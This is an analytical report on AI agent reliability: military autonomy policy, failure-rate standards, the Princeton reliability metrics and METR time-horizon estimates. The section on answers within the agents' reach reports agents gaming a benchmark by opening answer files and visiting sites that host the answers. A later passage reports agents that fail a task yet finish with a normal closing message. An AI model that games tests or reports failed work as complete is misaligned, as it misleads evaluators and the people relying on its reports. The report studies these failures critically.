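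On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the secretary of war to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In a letter that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. The Department does not appear to have published an update by early December. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, which it defines as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", but it gives no rate either.

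Other policies are moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, a separate document, to envisage systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An official responded that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the two countries got the United Nations to drop requirements for weapons to operate "predictably" and "reliably" from draft international rules. The Pentagon also plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Officials may therefore have to decide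 what failure rate is acceptable for many more weapons, with no public figure to guide them.

A rule can account for severity without setting a numerical limit on failures. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September 2026, that requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software functions. The rule is simple to apply, but it provides no way to tell when a model is good enough to work without the reviewer.

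### Choosing what to compare the system with

The formula gives an absolute standard, which does not depend on how well anyone does the job now. A parity standard requires the system to fail no more often than the person it replaces. A third standard compares the system with the best available alternative, which may be a person, a simpler program or the same system under supervision.

An agent can meet one of these standards and miss another. Suppose the refund agent fails on 0.3% of requests, the clerks it would replace fail on 0.5%, and the agent fails on 0.1% when a supervisor checks its doubtful cases. Without supervision, the agent misses the absolute standard of 0.2% but meets the parity standard. Whether it beats the best alternative depends on what the supervisor costs. The checks prevent 20 mistakes a day, which would cost $1,000 in total, so supervision is the better choice if it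 costs less than $1,000 a day.

Both sides can agree on an absolute standard before testing begins, but such a standard does not account for what happens when the system fails the test. An airline that rejected this agent and kept its clerks would lose $2,500 a day to mistakes instead of $1,500.

Parity avoids that result, and it is hard to object to a machine that makes no more mistakes than the person it replaced. The Department already compares new Claude models with human responses. However, for a fair comparison, someone must measure the human failure rate on the same mix of tasks, against the same specification, and account for the severity of failures. An agent that makes half as many mistakes as a clerk is no improvement if each mistake does three times as much harm.

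In principle, a system's failure rate should usually be compared with that of the best available alternative, because choosing a system always means rejecting some other option. Michael's question to Amodei about hypersonic missiles relied on this idea. In a counter-drone memo signed in September 2026, Hegseth likewise told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine. But they recommend experiments in training and exercises, which would produce evidence about failure rates without first accepting a higher rate in combat.

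Whether a system meets this standard depends heavily on which alternatives people consider. Under the directive, minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". That is reasonable as a general rule for weapons, but people deciding on a particular attack should still consider holding fire. A dangerous system can also meet the standard merely because every alternative is worse. An absolute limit on catastrophic failures would guard against this, although in an emergency it might rule out the least bad option.

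### Whether copies of one model make parity unsafe

Critics of the parity standard can argue that equal failure rates do not mean equal risk, because a hundred copies of one model may all make the same mistake, while a hundred clerks make different ones.

Suppose that both the clerks and the agent fail on 0.5% of 10,000 daily requests, or 50 a day on average. If the clerks' mistakes are independent, almost every day will bring between 30 and 70. The spread is wider when mistakes tend to occur together. For n requests and a failure rate p, the standard deviation, which measures how far a day's total typically lies from the average, is

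√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

where ρ is the correlation between failures on any two requests that day. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. With ρ at 0, the standard deviation is about 7 mistakes. With ρ at only 0.01, it is about 71. The average is still 50, but many quiet days now offset a few with hundreds of mistakes.

Simultaneous failures may not matter much for small refunds, because an airline can absorb a bad day if the yearly total is the same. They matter more when many failures at once do disproportionate harm. An army can survive one drone mistaking an ambulance for a military truck, but if every drone in a fleet makes that mistake at once, the result may be a massacre. Opponents can also exploit a shared weakness. A fraudster who finds wording that tricks one copy of a refund agent can use it on all of them, and an enemy who finds a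 decoy that fools one drone can use it on the whole fleet.

Shared mistakes also weaken checking. If two clerks each miss 1% of bad claims independently, both will miss the same claim only once in 10,000. If two copies of a model miss the same 1%, they will still let through one in 100. The Princeton researchers warn that when agents use each other's outputs, one agent's mistake can also become a premise for the rest and cause correlated failures that are hard to trace.

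However, human errors are not fully independent either, since clerks who learn from the same faulty manual will misapply the same rule. Copies of a model also do not always agree. The airline agent, for example, approved the same refund on only three of five runs. Repeated mistakes are also easier to work around than scattered ones. Rabanser and colleagues point out that if an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, people can take over those tasks and leave it the rest, which they cannot do if it fails unpredictably at the same rate. A developer may also be able to correct a shared mistake in every copy at once, whereas an airline would have to retrain each clerk.

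Correlated errors are most dangerous before anyone notices them. A parity standard should compare AI with humans on the worst plausible day as well as the average one, and should limit how much harm a shared mistake can do before a person can step in. An airline could pause its refund agent whenever payments of one type rose sharply. A fleet of weapons might do all its damage before anyone saw a pattern, so matching the average human error rate would not be enough to justify using it unsupervised.

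## Measuring reliability apart from task success

Once an airline has decided that its refund agent may fail on at most 0.2% of its actions, it has to measure how often the agent fails. Most agent benchmarks run each task once and report the share the agent completes, which researchers call accuracy. Accuracy on a fair sample of the airline's own requests would give the airline the failure rate it needs. It would not show whether the same requests fail every time, whether the agent can detect its own mistakes, or how much harm those mistakes do.

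Rabanser and colleagues have made perhaps the fullest attempt to measure reliability apart from task success. They released a preprint in February 2026 and published a corrected and extended version later that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They use "reliability" in a special sense, explaining in an essay on the preprint that accuracy is broadly about the rate of failures and reliability is about their nature. Their reliability scores are therefore not probabilities of success and are not directly comparable with a required failure rate.

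### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two older measures show why repeated runs matter. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The airline agent that approves a valid refund three times in five has a success probability, p, of about 0.6 per attempt. Over five attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@5) is 99%, and its chance of succeeding every time (pass^5) is 8%.

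Researchers adopted pass@k for code generation, where it measures whether at least one of k attempts succeeds. This suits programming because a programmer can ask for ten versions of a function, test each and keep one that works. An agent that issues airline refunds can't choose among several attempts in this way. The 2024 paper "tau-bench", which presents a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k to measure whether an agent handles the same request correctly in all k attempts.

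Agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly on both pass^5 and pass@5. Suppose one agent always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and never completes the other 20, while another has an 80% chance of completing each task. Both are 80% accurate, but the first scores 80% on both measures, while the second scores 33% on pass^5 and almost 100% on pass@5.

Testers have to estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. The usual estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents on simulated tasks, gives the example of an agent with eight successes in ten runs. Only one of the 45 groups of eight contains only successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* presents this as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But if the agent's true success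 rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but ten runs are too few to give a dependable figure for eight successes in a row.

### How the study worked

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

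The Princeton team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and a program checks the final answer against a reference answer. In tau-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer, and a program compares the airline's database at the end with the correct one. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26. Each of these tasks counts for almost four percentage points of accuracy.

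Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The team then changed the conditions. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In another test, each tool call had a 20% chance of failing. A third test renamed data fields and changed date and time formats. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

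The table lists the twelve metrics, all on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. The ranges come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public leaderboard that averages each agent's results over the two benchmarks.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
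| Consistency | Trajectory (mix) | Whether runs use the same types of action in the same proportions | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Trajectory (order) | Whether runs take their actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resource | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Fault | How much accuracy remains when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | How much accuracy remains when data formats and tool interfaces change | 0.82–1.00 |
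| Robustness | Prompt | How much accuracy remains when the wording of the request changes | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
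| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen | 0.39–0.88 |

In their summary for the conference, Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models have become far more capable over two years but only slightly more reliable. The 15 agents' accuracies range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. The significance of this contrast depends on how the scores work.

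### Consistency and the corrected formula

Outcome consistency starts from p̂, the share of a task's runs that succeed. In the final version, each task scores

(2p̂ − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails. With five runs, a task with four successes scores 0.36 and one with three successes scores 0.04.

The preprint's formula gave all such split results a score of 0. It divided the variance of a task's outcomes by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the result from 1. But pass-or-fail outcomes can have only one variance at a given success rate, p̂(1 − p̂), so the ratio was the same for every split task. The preprint also used the sample variance for the task's outcomes, which is 1.25 times as large with five runs. Every split task therefore scored −0.25, which the software raised to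 0. The preprint's measure was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

Four readers independently reported the mistake. Princeton describes the fix as a switch to the ordinary variance, but that alone would still have given every split task a ratio of exactly 1 and a score of 0. The new formula produces the smooth scale because it also divides by 0.25, the largest variance a pass-or-fail task can have. Rabanser and colleagues had reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75% in their essay. The tracker's scores are higher, from 0.55 to 0.87, although they cover a slightly different set of models.

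The new score is somewhat too high on average when there are few runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task its expected score is 0.2, because luck often produces a lopsided split. In general, with K runs per task, the score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends separating such uncertainty in the estimate from variation in the agent's own behaviour, whereas the Princeton score combines the two.

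The other three consistency metrics concern how an agent reaches its result. Suppose an agent looks up a booking, checks the refund policy and pays the refund, then on the next run does the first two steps in reverse order. The two runs have the same mix of actions, so the first trajectory metric gives 1. The second counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. Here, two changes to three actions give a score of 0.33.

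All 15 agents in the tracker score higher for consistency in the mix of actions they take than in the order. Rabanser and colleagues take this as a sign that agents can identify which actions a task needs but plan them differently each time. This variation is a problem when an auditor has to check that every refund followed a procedure, but it does little harm when any order works. The researchers accept this and suggest that users leave out the trajectory metrics where variety is useful.

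Resource consistency is based on the standard deviation of each cost divided by its average. The tracker's scores correspond to costs that typically vary by about 20% to 40% between runs of the same task. An airline can budget for that variation more easily over thousands of requests than for a single request.

### Robustness to faults and rewording

Each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent that is 60% accurate normally and 54% accurate on reworded tasks has a prompt robustness of 0.90.

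Most models scored close to 1 for tool faults and changed formats. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tested only a small part of what can change in real use. The fault test may also have been easier than its 20% fault rate suggests. In their published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before passing an error to the agent. The successive retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working, so all three fail only about one time in ten. If the software ran this way, the agent met an error in about 2% of its calls. A high score would then be evidence that agents cope with occasional errors, but much weaker evidence of how they handle an hour-long outage of the booking system.

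Rewording the request separated the models more clearly. Most of the newest models lost little accuracy on tau-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. The team attributes this difference to tau-bench allowing few valid sequences of actions, which limits the damage from a slight misreading. A GAIA agent that misreads a question may start an entirely different web search and build on the mistake.

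Some of the loss may come from the paraphrases themselves, which are supposed to keep the meaning exactly. In one published example, a traveller's "3 checked bags" become just three bags, though the main tests used a milder style of rewriting. In another, a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower becomes a question about Paris, which leaves the agent less to work out. If a paraphrase changes the question, an agent that answers the new question correctly should not lose marks. The team describes filtering out paraphrases that were too short but does not report having people check the meaning.

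### Whether an agent knows when it has failed

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. To measure this, the team sorts tasks into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtracts the average gap from 1. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

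An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a refund agent gets 80 of 100 requests right. If it states 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for finding the 20 mistakes. If it states 95% for each success and 60% for each failure, its calibration falls to 0.84, but it separates the two groups perfectly. The Brier score, which reflects both qualities, is

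1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (The usual Brier score omits the subtraction from 1, so that lower is better.) The first pattern scores 0.84 and the second 0.93. The second is the more useful to an airline that wants people to check the doubtful cases.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did best. Overconfidence remains common on tau-bench, while on GAIA Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. Discrimination has improved much less evenly. On tau-bench it has generally risen in newer models, but for most of them, the results with the highest confidence were still no more accurate than a random selection. On GAIA most models' confidence ratings contained some useful information, but the latest models' ratings were no more informative than those of earlier models, and some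 were less informative. The most accurate agent in the tracker has a discrimination score of only 0.54.

These results depend on asking the agent for a number afterwards. A reviewer on PREreview, a preprint review platform, objects that such self-reports are often badly calibrated and change with the wording of the question. Rabanser and colleagues chose the method because companies that use frontier models through ordinary interfaces cannot inspect the models' internal calculations. The scores are therefore a fair guide to what a customer can learn by asking the agent, but a developer with access to those calculations might find better warning signs.

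### Safety and the AI judge

By safety, the study means only how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how bad the consequences are. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. For harm severity, the team takes the worst violation in each offending task, gives it a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and subtracts the average weight from 1. The combined score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

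Recent models broke far fewer rules than earlier ones. On tau-bench, the most common violations were financial, such as charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a concern for anyone planning to let an agent issue refunds.

Rabanser and colleagues leave the combined safety score out of the overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and does the worst possible harm on the other 1% gets a safety score of 0.99. They advise treating safety as a separate condition that an agent must meet. This is sensible, but it means a high place on the leaderboard is no evidence of safe behaviour. The agent in second place broke a rule in about 6% of tasks.

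GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was the judge. The PREreview reviewer notes that the study does not establish how accurately GPT-4o judges harm, and the team lists this as a limitation. GPT-4o rated the severity of errors from 0 to 10 and was told to treat 6 to 8 as high and to rate leaks of personal data in that range. But when the team converted the ratings into weights, it counted anything up to 8 as medium at most, so such a leak got half the weight of the worst errors. The team reports that most violations were low to moderate in severity, but a different conversion could make the same violations look considerably worse. Until people have checked a sample of the judge's decisions, the fall in violations from old to new models is better supported than any particular severity score.

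### Whether the scores are independent of capability

On a single task, an agent's success rate alone determines its outcome consistency score, so this metric is not independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1. The score falls to 0 as the success rate rises to 50%, then climbs back to 1 as the success rate reaches 100%, so above 50% every improvement in capability also counts as an improvement in consistency.

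Over many tasks, the metric measures more than accuracy. The two agents described earlier are both 80% accurate, but they would score 1 and 0.36 because their successes are distributed differently across the tasks. Accuracy still sets a minimum score. An agent with an average success rate of a cannot score below (2a − 1)², which is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%.

The tracker's figures follow this pattern. The four agents with accuracy above 74% have outcome consistency between 0.81 and 0.87, while the ten with accuracy between 27% and 72% score between 0.55 and 0.73. The weakest agent, with 16.7% accuracy, scores 0.80, higher than any of those ten, presumably because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. The study found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the team suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving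 a task. But some small models may also look consistent because they seldom succeed.

The Brier score depends on accuracy too. An agent that always states 80% confidence gives no indication of which answers are likely to be wrong, but it scores 0.84 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.46 if it is right 17% of the time.

The overall scores therefore rise with accuracy. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between the two is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, so an organisation could predict most of the ranking from accuracy alone. The scores still add some information. Two agents with accuracies of 27.6% and 27.9% have overall scores of 0.76 and 0.72, and the most accurate agent ranks only third overall.

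Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but reply that no current model is close to this on realistic tasks, and that models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. This is a persuasive reason to look at the individual metrics, but it gives less support to the idea that overall reliability is a separate quantity that can stay the same while capability grows.

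### What the overall score combines

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency weights its outcome, trajectory and resource scores equally, and predictability is the Brier score alone. The Brier score therefore makes up a third of the total, while outcome consistency makes up a ninth, the same as the resource score, which measures how steady an agent's costs are.

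These weights can change which agent a buyer chooses. The tracker gives one agent with 50.3% accuracy an overall score of 0.80, and another with 52.8% accuracy a score of 0.73. The first does better on robustness and the Brier score, but its outcome consistency is 0.55, compared with 0.73 for the second. A company that mainly wants the same request to get the same result every time should probably prefer the second agent, despite its lower overall score.

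The PREreview reviewer criticises the equal weights for this reason and asks whether some metrics overlap, which would count the same quality twice in the total. The team says users can choose their own weights. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a better solution for decisions about autonomy. It adopts many of the Princeton measures but keeps them separate, and sets a minimum for each before testing starts. Steady costs then cannot make up for an agent's poor compliance, and nobody can adjust the weights after seeing the results.

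The way the score is calculated also explains part of why reliability has risen less than accuracy. Robustness is a ratio to the agent's own normal accuracy, so even weak agents score well on it, and the tracker's lowest robustness average is 0.84. The least accurate agent gets an overall score of 0.69. In practice the scale starts far above zero, so a gain of 0.1 in reliability is not equivalent to a gain of ten percentage points in accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues note that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly in absolute terms, since a straight line through the preprint's results would have reached perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt that progress will be linear, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

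Averaging over the two benchmarks also obscures how much a model's scores differ between them. Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5*, a page of the tracker, lists that model's consistency as 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. The study used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and another scaffold might have changed the results. The evidence is stronger for particular weaknesses, such as poor discrimination on GAIA and sensitivity to wording, than for a general law that reliability lags behind capability.

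### Answers within the agents' reach

While preparing the final version, the Princeton team found three ways agents could reach the GAIA answers. Agents could open a folder containing a file with the correct answer, although they were supposed to receive only another part of that file. The names of attachment folders included the benchmark's name, so an agent could work out what it was working on. Many agents browsing the web went straight to sites that host copies of the answers.

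The team removed the answers from the file and the benchmark's name from the folder names, and blocked common sites that host GAIA. It also fixed faults that had made the test unfairly hard, including a missing piece of software that caused every task with an Excel spreadsheet to fail.

An agent that looks up the answer can appear accurate, consistent and rightly confident without being able to do the task. The preprint's GAIA results are therefore less trustworthy than the final ones, though in the final runs some agents may still have found copies on sites that weren't blocked. After making these repairs and adopting the new formula, the Princeton researchers still found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, so the main result did not depend on the errors. Agents on Tau-bench can't look up answers online because they work in a closed simulation.

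### Results for newer models

By late 2026, other researchers had run repeated tests on models newer than any in the Princeton study. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times. A program then checked whether the model had changed the right records and made no unwanted changes. The table shows five of the models.

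| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same accuracy, but Astra succeeded on every attempt at more than three times as many tasks. This is clearer evidence than the Princeton totals that accuracy misses important differences in reliability. A company could give Astra the kinds of task it always completes and leave the rest to staff. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, so it would suit work where a program can check each attempt and rerun the model if it fails.

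The results also suggest that some newer models are much more consistent, though the trend is uneven. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks every time, compared with 70 for Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.6-sol did worse than the older GPT-5.4. The figures are not directly comparable with Princeton's because the AI playing the customer varied its wording between attempts, so the test measured robustness to wording as well as consistency. Most of the models also ran with some deliberate randomness instead of a temperature of zero.

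Two smaller comparisons support the same conclusion. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran agents repeatedly on 50 tasks and found that the share of tasks on which an agent's score changed between runs ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet. On a set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time, so its success on the other 12 was partly luck. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) found the opposite problem, with agents repeating the same failures. On one group of analytical tasks, 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got right on all three attempts, and because the same failures recurred, rerunning the tasks and looking for disagreement would not have exposed them.

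None of these models comes near the airline's requirement on such tasks. The tasks in the study by Li and colleagues take about six actions on average, so an agent that failed on 0.2% of its actions would fail on about 1.2% of tasks, while Claude Opus 5 failed on 33.5%. The tasks are probably harder than typical refunds, but the agent would have to do far better on routine requests to close that gap.

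Many of the failures would also be hard to notice. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models and found that in 81% of the attempts, the agent changed at least one record and then finished normally with a closing message. A manager who read only the agent's messages, or counted how many jobs it reported as complete, would have taken most of these failures for successes.

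## How failures accumulate over long tasks

A refund may take an agent only a few actions, but a software project can take hundreds, and one bad action can spoil the whole job. If any failed step ruins the task and steps fail independently, the task's success rate is the product of the steps' success rates. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of its 20-step tasks. At 99% per step, it completes 82%. To complete 99% of these tasks, it would have to get 99.95% of its steps right.

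METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills that single steps require.

### Correlated mistakes and repairs

When mistakes cluster in certain tasks, multiplying per-step success rates underestimates how many tasks an agent completes. For example, an agent that gets 99% of steps right on half of its 20-step tasks and 91% on the other half averages 95% per step. Multiplying that average over 20 steps predicts that it completes 36% of its tasks, but it completes about 48%, because many of its mistakes fall in tasks that it would have failed anyway.

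One mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which this happened in models that answer without reasoning first, while the accuracy of one reasoning model, Qwen3, stayed fairly stable over 100 turns. The later mistakes matter only if the agent could still have recovered from the first one, since each makes recovery harder.

Correcting its own mistakes can help an agent a great deal. If an agent gets 5% of steps wrong but fixes four out of five of those mistakes, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and it completes 82% of 20-step tasks. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that asking a model to reconsider can also spoil correct work. If the same agent spoiled 2% of its correct steps while checking them, it would complete only about 56% of these tasks.

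An agent can fix only the mistakes it notices in time. In the business tasks Li and colleagues studied, most failed attempts ended with a normal closing message, so those agents had probably noticed nothing wrong. Mistakes are also easier to fix in some tasks than in others. A coding agent can run its program, see an error and try again, whereas a refund agent can't easily recall money it has sent.

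### How METR measures a time horizon

Per-step figures are a poor guide to long tasks, so METR tests whole tasks and measures how success changes with their length. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, regardless of how long the agent takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity who average about five years' experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that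 about four people typically attempt each task, and that METR relies on an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without valid timings.

Each agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the curve that it fits to the results. For a task of length t, the predicted chance of success is

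p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make each model's results most likely, giving less weight to tasks that closely resemble many others. Setting p(t) to 80% gives

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

When β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. When β is 0.6, it is about a tenth.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can have a much higher or lower chance of success on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

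### The latest figures

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no margin of error, and METR's margins for earlier models were wide.

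METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite at the time take people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that it could not measure reliably beyond that length.

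Horizon estimates are sensitive to which tasks are included and to errors in the human timings. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts the Opus 4.6 horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of public research problems. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human timings as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the speed of progress is better established than any one model's horizon.

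### Ord's constant-hazard model

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests that success rates fall as tasks get longer because an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate would make sense if longer tasks contained more subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task, as in the 20-step example.

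Under this model, success falls exponentially, and an agent has a half-life, h, equal to its 50% horizon:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks completes a quarter of its two-hour tasks. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

The 80% horizon is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it. By the same formula, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/693. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would therefore have a horizon of nearly four hours at 80%, about ten minutes at 99% and about one minute at 99.9%.

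The table compares the first of these predictions with METR's estimates. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from *The Ineliminable Anchor*, and those for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both sets of figures predate METR's current methods or use its older set of tasks. The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 is derived from METR's statement that correcting for noisy timings would raise it by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The 80% figure for Mythos Preview comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

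| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 min | 20 min | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at least 4 |
| Ord's prediction | | | 3.1 |

Assuming a constant hazard rate predicts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results well, but the prediction is far off for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is less than a third of the predicted length.

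Success rates on real work at OpenAI also fell more slowly than they would if doubling a task's length squared the success rate. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Squaring the first rate would give about 21%.

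### What a flatter curve means

Ord has since given up the constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

p(t) = exp(−(λt)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the overall level of risk, and k determines how the risk changes during a task. When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of k clearly below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6. A k of 0.6 makes the 50% horizon about 6.6 times the 80% horizon. The value for people was lower, at about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

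A falling hazard rate might mean that agents are most at risk early in a task, perhaps because they misread the instructions or choose a bad plan, and that those that start well tend to finish. But the average hazard rate can also fall when the rate within each task is constant, if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. The average rate falls because the agent tends to fail the hard tasks earlier, so the tasks still in progress are increasingly the easy ones.

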